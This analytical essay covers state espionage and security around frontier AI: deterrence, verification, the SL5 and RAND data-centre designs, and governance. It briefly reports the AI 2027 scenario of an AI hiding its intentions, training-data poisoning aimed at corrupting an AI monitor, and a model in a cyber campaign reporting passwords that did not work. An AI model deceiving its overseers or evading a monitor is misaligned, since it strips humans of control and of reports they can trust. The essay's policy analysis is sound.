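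MAIM works only if each side knows what the other is doing, so some exposure is useful. Hendrycks and colleagues think that security strong enough to keep out a superpower is implausible, and that trying to achieve it could escalate the conflict. A state whose spies suddenly lost access to a rival's project might assume the worst, so by this argument a developer that is too well protected could be more dangerous than one that leaks a little.

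AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) accepts much of this reasoning but doubts that either side could see the other's progress well enough. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was about to win. They might also miss a new design that needed few chips. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in two American administrations, even though it came from a company that publishes its methods.

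If a breakthrough takes only days or weeks, spies may report it too late. Either side could also strike first because it fears the other is about to attack. Some states might plant false information to make their progress look slower, which would avoid sabotage but make true reports harder to believe.

High stakes lower the amount of evidence a state would need before attacking. Suppose an attack costs *C*, a rival's victory would cost *L*, and the attack works with probability *q*. If *p* is the chance that the rival really is about to win, attacking seems worthwhile when

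*p* > *C* ÷ (*qL*)

If losing would be ten times as bad as the attack and the attack is certain to work, a 10 per cent suspicion is enough to make attacking worthwhile. A state that acted on suspicions that weak would be wrong nine times in ten. If the attack works only one time in five, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Being better at sabotage therefore makes a state's threat to attack more believable, but it also makes mistaken attacks more likely.

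*Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, an American organisation that warns of extinction from advanced AI, raises both problems. MIRI argues that MAIM lacks clear red lines that anyone could monitor, that sabotage might not stop a project, and that the huge stakes make each side's calculation unstable. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is also sceptical. Neither critic claims that states would leave one another alone, and MIRI credits Hendrycks and colleagues with recognising that states can't be expected to sit idle.

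In their reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) also argue that states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone designed a system around it, and that suitable measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the threat would disappear if people stopped writing about it, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty of observing AI projects, since a state that can't tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one will make mistakes under any framework.

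### Why a secret race might provoke an attack

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government project to win a monopoly on superintelligence would invite attack. A rival would notice the chips, the buildings and the disappearance of leading researchers from public life, but it would not know how close the project was to success and could feel forced to act on a guess.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes a precedent in Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. American intelligence agencies had seen Iraq hide weapons programmes before, so the lack of direct evidence did not reassure them. In 2002 they concluded, almost entirely by presumption, that the programmes continued,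 and the United States invaded the next year.

The Iraqi case supports the claim that half-hidden programmes are dangerous, because outsiders knew enough to be afraid but couldn't learn enough to be reassured. South Africa's secrecy worked better, partly because other countries did not realise how far its programme had got. A frontier AI project would probably be more like Iraq's programme, since outsiders can see a large data centre but not the work inside it. The comparison is limited, however, because Iraq could not retaliate against the United States with nuclear weapons. China and the United States could both respond to an attack with force, which should make each more reluctant to attack the other.

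### The conflict between verification and secrecy

States could avoid some of this danger by agreeing to limit what they build and letting others check. Coe and Vaynman point out that arms cost a lot, so both sides would often be better off with an agreement. They explain that states rarely reach one because the access that lets a state check for cheating may also show it how to attack.

They set out two conditions. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must catch cheating often enough to make it not worth trying. The security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If τ is the chance of detecting a violation, a deal is possible only if

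τ(minimum for trust) ≤ τ(maximum for safety)

No inspection scheme can satisfy two rival states if, for example, one refuses to sign an agreement unless it has an 80 per cent chance of catching a violation, and the other thinks that any access giving more than a 60 per cent chance would expose its defences.

Exposure to spying has made some arms agreements possible, because each side could check the other's compliance without either having to admit inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers limited the building of battleships, which they could verify through espionage, but not armies or air forces. Britain feared that inspections of those forces would reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not trust Germany without inspections. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor without the other's help.

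Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit this way than equally powerful cyber weapons, because a warship is large and doesn't resemble anything civilian. They also expect inspections to be safer at a civilian firm with few military secrets than at a weapons factory, because inspectors are less likely to come across other secrets there. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a further difficulty, which is that states want to restrain the military uses of a technology without losing its civilian ones.

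Belfield is more hopeful about AI, because its largest projects need huge, visible and expensive infrastructure. He describes a method proposed by Shavit in 2023 that would let an auditor check a data centre for undeclared training runs. The auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't reply in time may be busy with such a run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about what it is computing.

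Such a check would reduce but not remove the conflict between verification and secrecy. To find out why a chip was busy, an inspector would need to know more about its work, which the owner wants to protect. Belfield discusses the check as a tool for a government supervising companies in its own country, where the inspector and the developer are not enemies. He acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or spreading training across many sites, made large data centres less important.

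According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. An agreement that both Washington and Beijing would reject today might therefore become acceptable without any new technology.

### The stolen weights in AI 2027

The most widely discussed account of AI theft is fictional and comes from AI 2027 (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of a race to superintelligence. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they wrote it by starting from the AI of 2025 and repeatedly asking what would happen next. In the scenario, Chinese intelligence spends 2026 trying to steal American AI secrets. Early in 2027 it steals the weights of an advanced model from OpenBrain, an invented American company, and the United States responds with cyberattacks that do little damage.

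Later, OpenBrain's newest system shows signs of pursuing its own goals. The company can stop and perhaps lose the race to China, which is only months behind, or continue and risk losing control of the system. In one ending, the company continues, the AI learns to hide its intentions, and the result is catastrophic. In the other, the company slows down, and humanity may come through safely.

The choice resembles the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a small lead leaves little room for caution. Abiri cites the scenario to illustrate how leaked model weights can eliminate the advantage that was supposed to allow for safety work, and how racing pushes governments from diplomacy towards coercion.

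A scenario can show how one event might lead to another, but it is not evidence that the events are likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole story happening is about 11 per cent. As of December 2026, no theft like the one at the centre of the scenario has been confirmed. The scenario is most useful to the debate over spying because it places the theft long before the decision it affects. A government that wanted room to slow down in a crisis would have to protect its lead well before it knew it needed one.

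### Whether theft spreads power or danger

Some people would welcome a more even balance of power, as the atomic spy Theodore Hall said he did. Hendrycks and colleagues think a monopoly on superintelligence would endanger everyone else. If the leading state had a reckless or oppressive government, a theft that narrowed its lead could make the world safer.

Stealing AI models gives power only to those who can steal them and have the chips to run them. A Chinese theft from an American developer would leave the two countries more equal without giving anything to Brazil or Kenya. It would not make the developer more accountable to the public. The balance would also be short-lived, because stolen models quickly become outdated.

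Theft spreads the danger more reliably, because the thief gets a model without the staff who know its faults, and may remove its safeguards. In an extension of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser of the race also cause a disaster, for example by testing its own version. Both sides then spent less on safety, because each paid for all of its own precautions but controlled only part of the risk. A successful theft creates much the same situation, because it gives a powerful model to a state that is still behind.

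The strongest argument for spying is that a state that knows its rival's progress is less likely to build against an imaginary threat or attack a harmless project. This holds only if the two are not so close that the news makes them race harder. A state can learn this without stealing the model's weights. But a spy who can read a developer's test results can often reach its methods as well, and AI Frontiers notes the fine line between watching a rival's progress and stealing secrets to beat it. The developer would also struggle to believe that an intruder had only wanted to monitor its progress.

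States could instead share technology by agreement. *The IAEA Solution* analyses pacts in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard promises not to pursue a particular dangerous technology. When the rewards of being first are high, such a pact works only if the gap between leader and laggard is the right size. Theft can change that gap. It also weakens the leader's bargaining position, because a laggard that can steal the discoveries has less reason to promise anything in return.

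## What protection would take, and what it costs

Keeping a leading intelligence agency out of an AI developer would take years of preparation and change how people there work. The security reviews reported in December 2026 rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The level meant to withstand a state's top-priority operations is SL5, two levels above that.

### The SL5 standard

The most detailed public plan for reaching the top level is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026 by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in 2025. OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA contributed, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months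 of deciding to.

The draft assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with skills well ahead of anything public and a budget of up to $1 billion, a hundred times what RAND assumes for a standard operation by an intelligence agency. The draft sets out 43 controls against such an attack, grouped in ten families and adapted from a general catalogue by NIST, the American standards agency. It starts with what takes longest to build, such as shielded rooms and new chips, and leaves many ordinary controls to later versions.

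| Part | Main requirements | What it should stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | No outside connection; weights kept in isolated enclaves with a physical cap on outgoing data | Remote break-ins and bulk copying | How low to set the cap; whether long-distance links can be made safe |
| Buildings | Windowless shielded rooms, double-door entrances, no wireless devices | Intruders, eavesdropping, reading of stray signals | Whether a company can credibly certify its own buildings |
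| Chips | Chips that decrypt data internally and run only signed code | Theft by someone who controls the server or taps its cables | Chips now on sale fall short |
| Staff | Five levels of vetting; two people for sensitive work | A lone bribed or planted employee | Companies can't vet as deeply as governments |
| Suppliers and data | Hardware inspections; quarantine for all outside data | Altered parts and corrupted training data | Nobody can reliably detect skilfully corrupted data |

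A weight enclave is a group of machines in one building that holds the model's weights and runs only tested, approved code. Researchers send requests into the enclave from a wider network that also has no outside connections. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, so the limit would still work if every alarm failed.

The draft doesn't specify a speed. For a 2-terabyte model to take ten years to leave, the cap would have to be about

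(16 × 10^12 bits) ÷ (3.16 × 10^8 seconds) ≈ 51,000 bits a second

At four bytes a token, that allows roughly 1,600 tokens a second. A public service producing a million tokens a second would need more than 600 times as much, so this design can't protect a model that the developer sells widely. Thiergart and colleagues intend it for a developer close to automating AI research, whose best model would be worth more used internally than sold. Even for that developer, 1,600 tokens a second is tight for thousands of AI agents. The researchers suggest removing the model's reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or having the model write plans that weaker models outside carry out.

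Anything too big for the cap has to travel between enclaves on encrypted drives. This may rule out training one model across several sites.

Smaller transfers between sites pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers. If an attacker had a 10 per cent chance of knowing a flaw in each device, they would have a 1 per cent chance of being able to defeat both, provided the manufacturers hadn't made the same mistake.

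The chips are harder to protect. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the server's main processor to protect their memory, and Nvidia doesn't design that protection to withstand physical attack. An intruder might also combine several permitted operations into one that leaks data. Developers can't add missing security features to a finished chip, so they have to persuade chipmakers to include them during design.

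Sabotage would remain possible even if nobody could steal the weights. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay by a researcher at Apollo Research, points out that a developer can restrict outgoing data much more easily than incoming data, because training needs so much incoming data. An attacker could plant examples in it that corrupt the AI system meant to monitor the others. The researcher thinks this would be far easier than stealing the weights. That is a judgement rather than a test result, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best current methods of detecting planted examples don't stop sophisticated attackers.

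### RAND's secure data centre

A data centre that only runs finished models is easier to defend. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes one that its designers think could be built now with proven technology. In 2024, RAND had judged SL5 out of reach.

The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and joins them with data diodes, which carry information in only one direction. A simple diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. An intruder who sent a harmful message in through such a link could not use the link to get anything out. Where the parts must exchange messages, engineers use formal verification, a mathematical proof that the rules for the exchange have the properties they specified. They also leave out every feature the system doesn't need, since any feature could contain a flaw.

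The answers still have to leave the building, and an attacker might hide data in them. A proof also covers only what the engineers thought to specify, and holds only if the hardware matches the design.

In return for this protection, users must accept limited connections, software that stays fixed and very restricted physical access. RAND therefore recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would suit a government that wanted to run a model on secret material, but would not protect other copies of the same model in ordinary data centres.

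### The price in time, people and money

Any design of this kind has to trade usefulness against protection. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) lists choices including how available the system must be, what it connects to, how materials move in and out, and how many people must be on site.

The burden is heaviest for research methods, because people have to carry those in their heads. At the second-highest of RAND's levels for methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include the following:

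- Staff report personal relationships, submit social media posts for review and take compulsory holidays, during which a colleague may notice something odd in their work.
- They work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and guards screen them as they leave secure rooms.
- Programmers give up AI coding assistants that run on outside servers.

At the highest level, all work on the most sensitive methods happens on approved sites, and researchers face travel bans and may not work across the top compartments. The rules allow no exceptions, even when systems are down. The restriction on working across compartments is particularly awkward in AI, where researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

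The specialists RAND consulted disagreed about these measures, mainly over whether the benefits justified the costs for a particular company. They generally didn't dispute that security was needed or that strict security was expensive.

Hiring would slow down too. Under the SL5 draft, every employee fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and the company repeats its checks every 13 to 18 months. People with more access must report foreign contacts, and those closest to the weights accept restrictions on later jobs. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to screen foreign citizens to the same standard, or how much monitoring the privacy laws of California and Illinois allow.

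*Implications of the AI security gap* predicts that strict security will hamper safety research more than other work, because much of that research involves experimenting on the newest model. Fewer people would be able to do this, and they would be limited to fewer kinds of experiment and spend more time waiting for approval. The paper still calls this "a minimal price to pay" for guarding a technology that could cause extreme harm.

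Nobody has measured how much security slows research, but a rough calculation can show how much protection would justify a given slowdown. Suppose security makes research 20 per cent slower, so that the developer loses 2.4 months of progress over a year. If a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead, the measures preserve the developer's lead on balance only if they cut the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 2.4 ÷ 7, or 34 percentage points. With a 10 per cent slowdown, the figure is 17 points. A developer that thinks only about its lead could reasonably refuse such measures, but a government that also worries about what a thief would do with the model has reason to accept a much smaller reduction in risk.

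The only public dollar estimate is very loose. An essay for the American think tank IFP, by members of the team behind RAND's 2024 study, puts the cost of full-scale SL5 facilities at "tens of billions". That appears to cover whole data centres, which developers would need anyway, so the extra cost of the security can't be worked out from it.

### Who should provide it

Companies already do some of this themselves. Anthropic has worked with the security firm Pattern Labs on confidential inference, which keeps customers' data unreadable except on servers verified as trustworthy. The same method could help protect weights. According to MATS, a research training programme, Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers. But FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that developers had no established standard for AI sites and had to improvise. NIST's July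 draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), looks for the gaps. NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, though companies don't have to use it.

The IFP essay gives two reasons why companies will spend too little on security. First, a developer bears only part of the harm from a break-in. For example, if a foreign state plants a back door for use in a war, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer. Second, a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind one that doesn't.

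The essay proposes a two-to-three-year national security sprint that the White House would coordinate. Defence researchers would develop ways to harden software, government hackers would attack the developers' systems every quarter, and intelligence agencies would share warnings. The government would build small centres for running models, then full-scale ones. It would own them, and private partners would help operate them, as they do at the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The aim is to have the tools ready without yet requiring anyone to use them. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* also proposes a government map of data-centre suppliers and rules to discourage Chinese components.

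Some of the people who recommend such programmes would profit from them. Gekker and colleagues include several employees of Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers. The researchers disclosed this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check for bias. The leaders and experts consulted for the study ranked a national strategy to deter foreign states from theft and sabotage as the top priority, ahead of any technical measure.

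A sprint alone would not make any company safer, since companies could ignore the tools. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compared four options for AI.

| Option | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces by law | High | High | High |
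| Approval for companies that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These are ratings by analysts, but the pattern is plausible. Only the first option would cover a company that didn't want to take part.

A state could go further and run frontier development itself. Belfield prefers a joint project between the United States, its allies and companies, with the largest training runs at a few heavily guarded facilities. He thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to technology companies or one country, but might take decades to set up. Concentrating the work would leave fewer places to defend, but it would also gather the best secrets in one place, where a spy could reach them, as Klaus Fuchs did at Los Alamos. A rival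 might also see the project as a bid for dominance.

The remaining option is to make the research itself secret by law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Mark and Scher consider this a reasonable precedent for AI, but expect problems under the First Amendment, whose protection of free speech probably covers algorithms, though not model weights. To stop researchers from publishing, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

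Blocking publication was hard even for hydrogen bombs. In 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from printing an article on how they work, but the government dropped the case six months later after a newspaper published similar material. It would probably be harder to convince a court to block a technique that makes chatbots cheaper to train. American law also couldn't stop the Chinese company DeepSeek from publishing the same idea.

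### What China does

China relies more on controlling people. Officials have advised leading researchers to avoid the United States, and The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. A counter-espionage law that took effect in July 2023 widened the definition of spying to cover any documents or data related to national security.

These measures make it harder for a foreign agency to approach a researcher at a conference, and for a foreign company to hire one. They don't protect against hacking, or against spies who recruit employees inside China. A researcher who can't travel also learns less from others.

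On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but not to serve foreigners through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licences for open-source releases. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* says that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

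The draft would therefore protect unpublished methods and the engineering of large clusters, while leaving Chinese companies free to win users abroad. It would not stop a foreign rival from distilling Chinese models through their public services. These priorities make sense for China because its best-known models are free to download, so it has less to lose from stolen weights than the United States does.

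### The case against heavy secrecy

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Matt Blaze, a researcher outside the government, found a serious flaw in the NSA's Clipper chip in 1994, after the agency had let outsiders test it. If nobody outside an AI company can examine its models, the public has to take its safety claims on trust. One answer is to admit vetted outsiders. The legal regime that Mitch and colleagues describe includes inspections, government break-in tests and whistleblower protections. These measures would catch many security failings, but a small group of cleared inspectors would miss problems that thousands of independent researchers might find.

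If a government keeps its AI programme closed and cannot credibly announce what its models can do, rivals can also come to fear a threat that doesn't exist and build weapons or models to counter it, as happened with the supposed missile gap.

A security drive is most likely to hurt researchers from the rival country. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, brought cases against several academics that later collapsed. In *Caught in the crossfire*, Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers. American AI depends heavily on researchers from China. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States.

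Driving out foreign scientists can do more harm than a spy would. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the American government revoked his security clearance over alleged communist ties. Five years later it let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme.

Supporters of strict security reply that vetting can look at conduct, debts and foreign contacts instead of birthplace. That would also work better, since screening by birthplace would not have flagged Theodore Hall or David Greenglass, who both spied at Los Alamos and were born in New York. Strict rules can also be limited to the small group that has to handle the weights. Methods are harder to confine, so the more a country tries to protect them, the more foreign researchers it will have to exclude or investigate.

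The dispute over publication is the hardest to settle, because openness helps everyone. American companies built their lead partly on the transformer, which Google had published. In favor of secrecy, Mark and Scher recall that physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld results on nuclear fission from 1940. One unpublished paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, chose heavy water instead and never got enough of it. But the same silence alerted Georgy Flyorov in the Soviet Union. Withholding a specific result for a year or two may be worthwhile when rivals are about to need it, but a general ban would deprive the leader of much of what it learns from others.

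### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Attackers have already gained from AI. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and demand ransoms. In the Chinese campaign Anthropic detected the next month, the model did most of the work itself, but it sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Models have improved a great deal since then. In the British and American tests of July 2026, the best ones fully exploited about half of the browser flaws they were given.

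Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws before attackers do. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software with little guidance, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). But finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. According to the IFP essay, attackers will probably adopt new AI tools faster, because defenders have to test and approve them first.

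Suppose each side finds any given flaw with probability *a*, independently of the other. The chance that the attacker finds one the defender missed is

*a*(1 − *a*)

In a program with 100 flaws, that gives the attacker 16 usable flaws when *a* is 0.2, 25 when it is 0.5 and 9 when it is 0.9. So AI that helps both sides equally could increase the number of usable flaws before reducing it. In reality the two sides would often find the same flaws, which favours a defender who looks first. A frontier developer can do this by using a new model to search its own systems before releasing the model.

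Formal verification could bring defenders much closer to finding every flaw in their software. It used to be very slow. Proving that the core of one operating system, seL4, was correct took 20 person-years. An engineer at the software company Galois reported in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Claude could complete many steps of such proofs but still needed an expert to manage the project. By October 2026, Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. In some cases it had to fix bugs in the library first.

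These proofs are real but limited. Some show that a single-threaded test program built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. A leading developer's software can run to billions of lines, most of which nobody has verified. The proofs will probably help most in small systems that rarely change, such as a weight enclave or RAND's secure data centre. They also weaken one objection to SL5, that software a company writes for itself has more undiscovered flaws than widely used tools.

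They do much less against other routes. Only four of the 38 methods of stealing weights on RAND's list consist of running unauthorised code, while twelve involve entering buildings or targeting people. AI may make some of those twelve easier, for instance by writing convincing messages to thousands of employees. For now, AI probably helps attackers more against hospitals and ordinary companies, which are slow to install fixes. A frontier developer that uses its own models to defend itself could gain an advantage over attackers in software, but a state could still bribe one of its engineers.
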